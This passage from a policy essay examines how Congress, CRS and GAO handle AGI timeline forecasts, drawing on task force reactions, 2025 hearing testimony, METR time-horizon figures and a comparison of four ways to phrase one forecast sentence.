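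The collected expert reactions to the task force's report were mostly about civil rights, state laws, copyright and competition. A predicted date for AGI would have drawn comment, so the task force most likely gave none. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, praised the task force for putting "demonstrable harms over speculative risks" and rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that rules that apply only after harm occurs would let serious, preventable harm continue.

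The Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety* criticized the report for using the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. The center lobbied for stricter rules. Its count is also weak evidence, because a report can discuss extreme risks without using that word.

The task force admitted, "We don't know what we don't know," which one reader quoted by Fox News called both refreshing and daunting. Its members also wrote that nobody should expect Congress to finish its work on AI policy in a single year. They favored legislating step by step and revisiting the subject as AI changes.

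That approach needs no forecast, but it assumes that Congress can keep up with AI progress. METR's time horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to at least 16 hours in March 2026, within a single two-year Congress.

### What members heard at two hearings in 2025

At a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on September 17, 2025, the chairwoman, Nancy Mace, said some experts warn that "artificial general intelligence or the singularity" is just a few years away. She said others think the singularity is decades away, "if it is even possible" (*Shaping Tomorrow*, hearing transcript).

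Mace's summary was fair and included dates, which CRS's 2024 defense primer did not give for AGI. But she did not name the experts or say how many there were, a weakness shared by the paired views in CRS papers. She also treated AGI and the singularity as the same thing. The singularity usually means a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows, and AGI could exist for years without causing it.

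The subcommittee then heard a much more specific forecast from Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He cited METR's finding that GPT-5 could do tasks that take engineers two hours and 17 minutes, and that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. He expected two more doublings in 8 to 14 months, which would take that length past a full workday between May and November 2026.

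Hammond correctly predicted that AI time horizons would lengthen, but they did so somewhat sooner than he expected. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February 2026. Hammond did not mention that METR's horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds only 50% of the time.

He was less cautious elsewhere in the same statement, calling it "plausible" that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would exist by the end of 2025. That forecast was almost certainly wrong, because Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, still failed roughly half of the software tasks that take a person about five hours. The committee's members heard both forecasts within five minutes and had no easy way to tell which was better supported.

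Hammond also told them that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected transformative AI "as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027." Listeners can easily mistake this earliest date for a best guess.

Clark had testified in June 2025 at *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said nobody knows when AGI might arrive. He then cited a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI may come sooner than anyone is prepared for. This is another attribution to unnamed people. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, told the committee that it is difficult, "if not impossible," to predict how the competition over AI will develop.

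### One sentence in four styles

A draft briefing might say, *Some experts believe that AGI could arrive in the next few years.* This invented sentence does not define AGI or identify the experts. "Could" might mean a 50% chance or much less, and "the next few years" might mean two years or five.

The first three versions below are also invented. The first takes its estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, whose answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. The last version is Clark's forecast as Hammond reported it.

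| Style | Rewritten sentence | What is gained | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence directive | *AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation is unlikely (20–45%) to exist by 2050. Confidence in this estimate is low.* | A definition, a date and a range | Readers hear "unlikely" and stop worrying |
| International report | *By 2030, AI may still need a lot of help with tasks that take people hours, or it may match people at cognitive tasks. Both are plausible.* | Concrete outcomes to plan for, without the term AGI | Readers assume the outcomes are equally likely |
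| House task force | *Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so Congress should address known harms now and return to the subject regularly.* | Something to do without a forecast | AI changes faster than Congress legislates |
| Hearing witness | *Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects transformative AI as soon as the end of 2026.* | A named source and a date that readers can check | Readers take an early date from an interested party as the general view |

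The first version is the most precise, but the word "unlikely" makes it somewhat misleading. People in the CIA survey most often took "unlikely" to mean 20%, half the panel's estimate. CRS would do better to drop the word and write that a 2026 expert panel's answers imply a chance of about 40%.

### The case against silence, and the replies

When a CRS or GAO paper does not discuss when AI might reach a given level of capability, members who still need an answer get one from witnesses, company executives or outside groups. The day after Mace's hearing, the Federation of American Scientists brought policymakers together in the Capitol to discuss what warning signs might precede more general and autonomous AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a race to AGI.

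Some of this advice is good, but party politics affects which witnesses Congress hears. The Oversight Committee's transcript identifies one of the three people who testified in September 2025 as the minority's witness. Another, Kinsey Fabrizio, represented a trade association with over 1,200 member companies and asked for a ten-year pause in enforcing state AI laws. Whether ten years is reasonable depends on how much AI will change by 2035, so a nonpartisan account of the forecasts would have helped members judge her request.

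Defenders of the two offices can reply that AI forecasts have a poor record. The FrontierMath forecast underestimated the pace of progress, and Hammond's date for superintelligent scientists was too early. Bengio and colleagues also concede that researchers cannot reliably predict when particular abilities will appear. A wrong date could damage an office that both parties need to trust, whereas GAO can win praise without giving such dates, as it did when Senator Markey publicly applauded its 2025 assessment of generative AI's environmental effects.

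This is a good reason for CRS and GAO not to make their own forecasts. It is a weaker reason to leave out other people's, because an analyst can report a forecast together with its errors. ODNI tells intelligence analysts that they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong." That rule would be too strict for CRS, because intelligence officers have secret sources and a duty to make such judgments. But its reasoning still applies, since a reader who gets no estimate will often assume that little will change.

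A second reply is that definitions of AGI conflict, so any predicted date depends partly on the definition chosen. The OECD's scenarios mostly avoid this problem by describing what AI would be able to do. An analyst who adds a forecast to a two-page briefing also has to cut something else. Still, Mace fitted both sides of the timing debate into two sentences, and lack of space is a weak reason to leave forecasts out of longer reports, such as Harris's 12-page overview of 2023.

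CRS does much of its work in private. Its analysts write confidential memoranda for individual offices and brief members in person, so some members may have received detailed accounts of AGI forecasts that never appeared in a public paper. The lack of such accounts in its published work therefore does not prove that CRS told Congress nothing about these forecasts.

But a private memorandum mainly helps the office that asked for it. A new member who does not know such forecasts exist is unlikely to request one, and outside experts cannot correct mistakes in the memorandum because they never see it.
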